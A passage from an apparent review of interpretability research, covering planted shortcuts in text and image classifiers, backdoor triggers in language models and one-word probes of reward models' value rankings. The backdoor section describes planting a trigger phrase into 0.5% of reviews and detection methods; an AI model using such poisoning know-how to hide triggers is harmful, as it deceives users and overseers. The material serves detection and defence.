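The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one of the ten that failed the test for both models. The test may have had too few examples, because the pattern occurred in only about 1% of contradictions and removing it still lowered the average probability by 7.4 points. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that a pattern's association with a label can differ from a model's use of it, because both models learned from the same data.

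On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found no evidence that BERT used sentiment words such as "awful" or "superb". Removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. The researchers expected this, because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten reviews presumably expressed the same opinion in other words. BERT could have relied on "awful" in the original and on its replacement in the edited version. The result of a swap therefore depends on the replacement, much as a one-word score depends on the neutral input. A one-word probe might give "awful" a strongly negative score without contradicting this finding.

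The study also shows that looking only at the top ten words can miss other influential ones. In a dataset of online comments, the ten words with the highest PMI for toxicity were all insults. UNMASK also found patterns covering six of the dataset's eight identity groups, and removing these patterns lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. Those figures are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. Insults could also fill the top places in a one-word ranking, so an auditor should check the scores of specific identity words too.

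### Planting shortcuts in the training data

Real giveaways leave some doubt about what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, removed most of this doubt by adding artificial ones. They used short sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied enough texts to make each dataset 20% larger, inserted special tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled the copies according to one of three types of rule.

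- **Single token.** The token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The tokens #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, the researchers also put only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a model had examples in which a token was present but the rule did not apply.

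Two checks confirmed that the models relied on the shortcut. First, models trained on the mixed data had to correctly classify almost all new texts labelled by the rule, and every one scored at least 99.7%. Second, models with the same design but trained only on the original data had to do no better than guessing on these texts. They all scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. The models trained on the mixed data had still learned the original task, since their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points.

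Bastings and colleagues then compared four types of explanation method.

- Gradient length measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in a token's vector.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the vector itself.
- Integrated Gradients works as it does for images, with a filler text in place of the filler image.
- LIME hides random sets of tokens many times and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

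The table gives precision on SST2, meaning the proportion of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. The researchers counted the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. An LSTM is a recurrent network, like Hu and Flaxman's text model.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
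| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT but the worst for the LSTM on the two-token rules. Its precision of about 0.5 for the LSTM suggests that it often found one token and missed the other. A method that worked with one token therefore did not necessarily work with two.

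The filler also mattered, as it does for images. For BERT and the single-token rule on IMDB, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 with the mask token as filler, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. All these results come from one training run per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Which shortcuts a one-word probe could find

Bastings and colleagues' rules imply what a one-word probe should find, although their paper did not test one-word inputs. Suppose a model has learned one of these rules perfectly, and its logit for label 1 is +6 when the rule indicates label 1 and 0 when the rule does not apply.

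| Rule | Inclusion effect of #1 | Removal effect of #1 where the rule indicates label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | +6 | +6 |
| Token in context | 0 | +6 |
| Ordered pair | 0 | +6 |

The one-word probe finds the single-token shortcut but misses the two shortcuts that depend on a pair of tokens. Deleting #1 from a suitable text reveals all three. In both two-token rules, the effect comes entirely from the interaction between the tokens, so each token's Shapley value would be +3.

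For the token in context, counting words in the training data could work better than probing the model. Suppose #1 occurs in 300 texts with the third token, all with label 1, and in 100 texts without it, half with label 1. Then 350 of the 400 texts, or 88%, have label 1, so #1 correlates strongly with the label. Its one-word score is still zero, because the model has correctly learned that #1 alone doesn't indicate the label. Counting single words would miss the ordered pair, though, because #0 and #1 are equally common with both labels.

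Testing the classifier on two-word texts would find both rules, but 1,000 words make 999,000 ordered pairs. Inserting #1 into real texts takes less compute, but it would reveal the token-in-context rule only in texts that already contain the third token.

Real models may not follow the rules so exactly. A network might give #1 some weight even without its partner, and then a probe could detect part of a two-token shortcut. The network might also fail to apply the single-token rule to a one-word text, since #1 always appeared with other words in training.

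Shortcuts that need several words also occur in real data. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignores the rest of the review. The token "3" alone does not indicate a bad review, so a one-word probe would probably miss this shortcut. It would also miss the words shared by premise and hypothesis, which had the largest effect in the MultiNLI results above.

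### Captions as shortcuts in photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran a similar experiment with images. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In the others, some captions were random words. A noise level of 30%, for example, meant that each caption had a 30% chance of being random.

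The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels and tested them on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption and others on the picture. A model may therefore not use a planted shortcut, even a perfect one, so checks like those of Bastings and colleagues are necessary.

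Kim and colleagues used these networks to test their method, TCAV, which has three steps.

1. Collect example images of a concept, along with random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two groups, and use it to find the direction that corresponds to the concept.
3. Calculate the proportion of a category's images whose logit would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

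TCAV's examples of the caption concept were images in which every pixel outside the caption was shuffled. These images resemble one-word inputs, with the shuffled pixels as the neutral input, but TCAV uses them to find a direction inside the network and then measures that direction's effect on full images. The TCAV scores closely matched the results on photographs without captions.

The researchers also asked 50 online workers to judge the networks from saliency maps, which highlight the most important pixels. In 52% of cases, the workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. The experiment does not show whether the maps were unfaithful or just hard to interpret.

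### Planted names and triggers in language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews as a more natural kind of shortcut. They trained GPT-2 with one name that appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The researchers then swapped names in test reviews.

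| Review | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the name linked to the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in the later layers, which responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. This suggests that the name would also have a strong effect if it were the only text in the review. They compared only methods that explain full reviews, so they did not test this. A probe limited to single tokens might miss a name such as "Morgan Freeman", which has at least two tokens.

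Researchers who study backdoors have come closer to testing one-word rankings. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model so that a trigger in the input produces the output the attacker chose. *TokenScanner* (2026) inserts every token in the vocabulary into prompt templates and ranks the tokens by the model's response. These are inclusion scores, but the models generate images from text instead of classifying it. Words related to the trigger can also score highly, such as "fashionable" when the trigger is "fashion".

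*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also looks for triggers, but without running the model on any input. It ranks tokens using how training changed a small language model's weights. For six two-word triggers, such as "Marble cascade:", the top token belonged to the trigger in all six cases with two of the reference measures and in four with a third. The method returned only one token of each phrase, so finding the full trigger would take further work.

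*CSO-LLM* (2026) has the most relevant test because it scores single tokens on a text classifier with a planted trigger. The researchers trained two copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews, one of them on clean data. For the other, they added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. They then scored tokens by how strongly the model favoured the target label (positive). They concluded that these scores could not reliably reveal the backdoor, because ordinary words with strong sentiment also scored highly.

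Excluding the high-scoring words would probably also exclude "seriously". This suggests that the planted word scores high but does not stand out from ordinary sentiment words. If a clean model is available, ranking words by the difference between their scores in the suspect model and in the clean one might separate the planted word from the ordinary ones.

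## Reward models scored on every token in their vocabulary

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number estimating how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the same question, then ranked the tokens by score.

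### One number instead of categories

Reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The usual training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

One of the ten models gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "miracle" a score of 3.86. The difference of 0.70 means the model predicts that people would prefer "LOVE" to "miracle" 67% of the time.

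Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect this probability. Adding 10 to every response's score would not change it, so a score of zero has no special meaning and a negative score is not necessarily bad. The average score of a token was −30.4 in one of the ten models and 16.6 in another. To compare models, researchers therefore have to use each token's rank within a model or put the scores on a common scale.

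A reward model gives each token a single score, so ranking tokens by raw score produces the same order as ranking them by their probability of winning against a fixed alternative. With a classifier, ranking by logit and ranking by probability can produce different orders.

The prompt serves as the fixed context, as the mean image did for the Tumblr classifier, but it is not meant to be neutral, because the question determines what counts as a good answer. The probe is less artificial here in one respect, since a single word is a normal reply to a question that asks for one. Subtracting the score of an empty answer, like the blank-input correction for classifiers, would not change the ranking.

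### Ranking the whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They chose models that did well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 256,000. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank spaces.

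The table shows the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for four of the models, with variants of the same word merged. The two smaller GRM models come from the same developer.

| Reward model | Top five | Among the lowest twenty or so |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2B | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | words for violent crime, slurs, "Hitler", "pathologist" |
| GRM, Llama 3B | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination | mostly code, such as ".assertFalse"; "homosexuals", "jihadists" |
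| GRM, Llama 8B | love, a marker that ends the text, subjective, life, exists | words for violent crime, "Hitler", "genocide" |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination | code, "cigarettes", "Syria", "racism" |

"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for violent words come from training models to avoid harm, and the low scores for code fragments from training them to be helpful. This is plausible but hard to check, because the developers documented their training data poorly.

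Because the test covers every token, a word's absence from the top of the list is informative, which it was not in the Tumblr lists. But the vocabulary leaves out every word that the model splits into two or more tokens.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the models' token rankings correlated positively, but some much more strongly than others. On a separate list of 7,530 things and concepts, the average τ between two models was 0.55, so on average two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

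Models tended to rank tokens similarly if they had similar positions on the leaderboard or were built from the same base language model. Together, these two factors explained 80% of the variation in the correlations between models' token rankings, and leaderboard position accounted for most of that. The exact contributions are uncertain because ten models form only 45 pairs, and each model is in nine of them.

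### Asking for the worst thing instead

Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly affected the scores. With "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones, as they should. But many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few scored well on both, so the new ranking was not just the reverse of the old one.

A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose that a word's score has one part, g, that is the same for both questions, and another part, v, that depends on how good the thing is:

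r_best = g + v  
r_worst = g − v

Adding the two scores gives 2g, and subtracting them gives 2v. Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens in both ways.

Noncommittal answers such as "subjective", "depends" and "impossible" had some of the highest sums, while code and the names of groups of people had some of the lowest. For the Gemma 2B model, the twenty lowest tokens include "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics", but also "Germans" and "whites". For the Llama 3B model, the twenty lowest include "Jews", "Muslims" and "Mexicans", but also "Republicans".

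The low scores for "homosexuals" and similar words are weak evidence of prejudice, because the name of any group would be a strange answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The same words also score badly as answers to the opposite question, which suggests that the models penalise any mention of the groups. Christian and colleagues think the names occur too often in responses that people rejected, much as identity terms occur too often in the toxic comments used to train moderation systems. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid talking about these groups, which would be harmful in a different way.

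The differences give a cleaner list of good and bad things. At the bottom of the Llama 3B model's list, words such as "war", "cruelty" and "cancer" replace code fragments. This correction can change the order because it subtracts a different number for each word, whereas a class baseline is the same for every word. The correction works well only if g is about the same for both questions.

The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. For "greatest", scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. The scores therefore separated good words from very good ones more sharply than bad words from very bad ones, so the top of the ranking may be more informative than the bottom. For "worst", the pattern was reversed on average, but only five of the models showed the reversal.

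### Word frequency

A word might also score highly because it is common. Christian and colleagues tested this by relating each word's score to the logarithm of its frequency in English. They then repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment, because positive words tend to be more common than negative ones. The table shows how many of the ten models gave common words significantly higher scores.

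| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain much of the frequency effect for the two positive questions. For "worst", ignoring sentiment hides part of the effect, because positive words are common but are bad answers to that question.

The evidence that reward models generally prefer common words is therefore mixed. "Best" and "greatest" produce nearly the same scores, yet after the control, the effect is significant in two models for one word and five for the other. Some of the results were probably close to the significance threshold. The counts also do not show how many places a common word gains in the ranking.

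Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words before its developer turned it into a reward model. The effect could also come from human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which people preferred responses to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would also score familiar wording higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests a related effect in full responses: reward models may give higher scores to text in the style of the language models that produced much of their training data.

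Frequency also influences which words are tested. Common words are more likely than rare ones to be single tokens, so the ranking contains few rare words. Capital letters and spaces create duplicates, because " love", "love" and "Love" can be three different tokens, and one word can then fill several places in a top ten.

Models that split words differently are also hard to compare, because a word that is one token for Gemma may be two for Llama. Christian and colleagues therefore published additional rankings of only the tokens that both model families share. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes even more words.

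### Comparison with human judgments

To find out whether the rankings match human preferences, the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The data cover 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users among 7,530 items. The website turns these choices into ratings with the method used to rate chess players.

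The researchers asked the reward models "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored every item as an answer. The items averaged 2.1 words, so this was no longer strictly a one-word test. The average τ between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, which means the two ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. For individual models, τ ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The items below show some of the largest disagreements.

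| Item | Rank by people | Average rank by models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

The low correlation may have causes other than the models misjudging what people value. Users may have read "Which do you rank higher?" as a question about importance, which would explain why they put the universe first and gravity seventh. They also saw pictures, chose to take part, and probably do not represent the wider population. Some items had very few ratings, and one appeared in only six comparisons.

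The results for sex and for Black people are harder to attribute to the question's wording, because they match the low scores for sensitive topics in the token rankings. The models also agreed with each other much more than they did with people, so their errors are not just random.

### Differences between Llama and Gemma

The two smaller GRM models had the same developer and the same preference data, but one ranked "freedom" first and the other "love". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this reflected a general difference between models built on Llama and those built on Gemma.

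They replaced the single question with 54 versions, 27 positive and 27 negative. The positive versions combined three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for one word. The negative versions had the same structure.

The researchers also compared groups of words. They used a list that psychologists had compiled and validated, with words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others (such as "love" and "friends"). For each model and question, the researchers calculated the median rank of the words in each group.

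For positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, both differences reversed. The averages for the two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a difference of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

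The Llama models rank agency words like "freedom" higher than the Gemma models do, but they don't generally rank them above communion words like "love". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Llama models included 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words, while those in the Gemma models included no agency words and five communion words.

The reversal is important evidence that the difference concerns values. If the Llama models simply gave agency words higher scores whatever the question, they would also rank them higher as answers to "What is the worst thing ever?" In a second word list, covering five moral themes, only the rankings of words for care clearly reversed. The Llama models ranked words for authority higher for both positive and negative questions, and the Gemma models did the same with words for loyalty and sanctity. These three results may therefore reflect how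 acceptable or familiar the words are to the model more than how highly it rates the things they describe.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference from the language models they came from, those language models should show it too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 questions. For positive questions, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. Earlier versions of both models, not yet trained to follow instructions, showed the same differences.

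The researchers then looked for the biggest differences across the whole shared vocabulary. Their method starts from a formula for the ideal result of training a language model with a reward:

π_new(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, β sets the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

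β r(y) = log π_new(y) − log π_base(y) + constant

The difference between two language models' log-probabilities can serve as a reward score, even if nobody trained one model from the other. Training the first model on this reward would turn it into the second.

The problem is that rare tokens can have enormous log-ratios. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability in the two models. If p and q are its probabilities, the weighted score is

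½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The following figures are invented to show the effect.

| Token | p | q | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| Code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.0000000035 |

The code fragment has the larger log-ratio, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. Weighting reduces its score almost to zero.

To test the score on a case where the correct result was known, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer positive questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "tradition" and "duty". They then compared it with the original model on nine questions they had left out of training. All ten words ranked in the top ten by weighted score, and words from the other moral themes scored practically zero.

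This test checks the method against words known to be influential, a check that most one-word rankings lack. Comparing an altered model with its original also avoids the difficulty in *CSO-LLM*, where a planted trigger was hard to distinguish from ordinary words with strong sentiment. But the test was fairly easy, because the altered model answered every test question with one of the ten words. One of the seven alternative scores did equally well, and the researchers preferred theirs partly because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. The test also validates only the comparison of language models, not a reward model's ranking of tokens.

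When the researchers compared the small Llama model with the small Gemma model, "Freedom" was the token that most favoured Llama. The token that most favoured Gemma was a formatting symbol, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. The Llama end of the list also contains fragments such as "Wis", "Har" and "Cur", presumably the beginnings of "Wisdom", "Harmony" and "Curiosity". A chatbot's first token is often only part of its answer, so scores for whole-word tokens miss some of the words it would produce.

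### Training reward models on the same data

The reward models on the leaderboard differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same settings and preference data for both. One dataset had about 77,000 human preferences. They also took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from another dataset.

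In the runs with the 77,000 preferences, they saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary for the "greatest thing" question. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The remaining gap stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. By then, the Gemma model had raised words such as "choice" in its ranking and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama model had raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

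The source of the preferences made little difference to the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the gap largely disappeared with about 100,000 or more preferences. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and 106,000 preferences did not close its gap with Llama. The publicly available GRM models still differed after training on more than 630,000 preferences, but their developers used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its own preferences.

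This is the best evidence in either study that the base model causes the difference, but it is limited. The researchers measured the gaps with one question. They also used fixed random seeds and reported no repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much a gap would vary by chance. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* describes a similar result for language models, whose values changed most early in training and continued to depend on the base model.

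### What the extra checks accomplish

The follow-up study of reward models addressed several weaknesses of Hu and Flaxman's design, though each of its checks has limits.

- **Many questions.** Averaging over 27 versions makes it unlikely that an odd phrase caused the result. But all 27 ask for the best thing in the world, so the models might behave differently if asked what makes a good job or a good friend.
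- **Groups of words.** A median over dozens of words is much steadier than the rank of "freedom" alone, which could depend on capitalisation or a second meaning. The cost is that a group can hide exceptions, and the result depends on who chose the words.
- **Several models.** Scoring the same words with Llama and Gemma models cancels any advantage that common words have in both. It does not cancel a difference in how strongly the two families favour common words.
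- **Controlled retraining.** Changing only the base model separates its effect from that of the preference data. None of the other one-word studies trained models in this way to find the cause of a ranking.

Researchers could apply most of these checks to an ordinary classifier. For the Tumblr lists, they could compare groups of words for anger and annoyance across classifiers built on different word vectors. They could not directly reverse the question, because an emotion classifier has no prompt to change.

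### Full-length responses

These checks make the single-word results more reliable, but chatbots usually write sentences. In the first study, Christian and colleagues used an automatic search to find longer responses with very high or low scores. They found similar patterns, including low scores for code and high scores for noncommittal answers. However, many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical, and the searches covered only one model. The searches show which responses can get extreme scores, but the patterns may be quite different among responses a chatbot would actually write.

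In *The Dialect Tax*, a study of how language models treat different varieties of English, Elle (2026) compared single tokens with longer texts. Elle used the "greatest thing" question to score tokens that occurred only in Standard American English texts, such as "Calculate", and tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna". Across ten reward models, the dialect tokens scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher.

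Elle then gave the models complete reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, each followed by the same correct answer. The models tended to score the answer higher after the standard version for algorithm problems, but higher after the dialect version for logic and planning problems. The difference for mathematics was not significant. The preference for dialect tokens therefore did not carry over consistently to full texts.

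The two tests are not directly comparable, because the first varied the response and the second varied the prompt. The groups of tokens differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A more comparable test would rewrite only the response.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested other features, such as length, by changing them one at a time in full responses and comparing the models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers traced these biases to imbalances in the training data and reduced them somewhat by training on examples that corrected the imbalances.

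The same approach would work for agency and communion. Researchers could take ordinary requests for advice and write two equally good answers to each, one emphasising independence and the other relationships. If the one-word results carry over to full answers, Llama-based reward models should favour the independence answer more often than Gemma-based ones. Christian and colleagues did not run this test in either study. They also did not train chatbots with the different reward models to see whether one would talk more about freedom and the other more about love.
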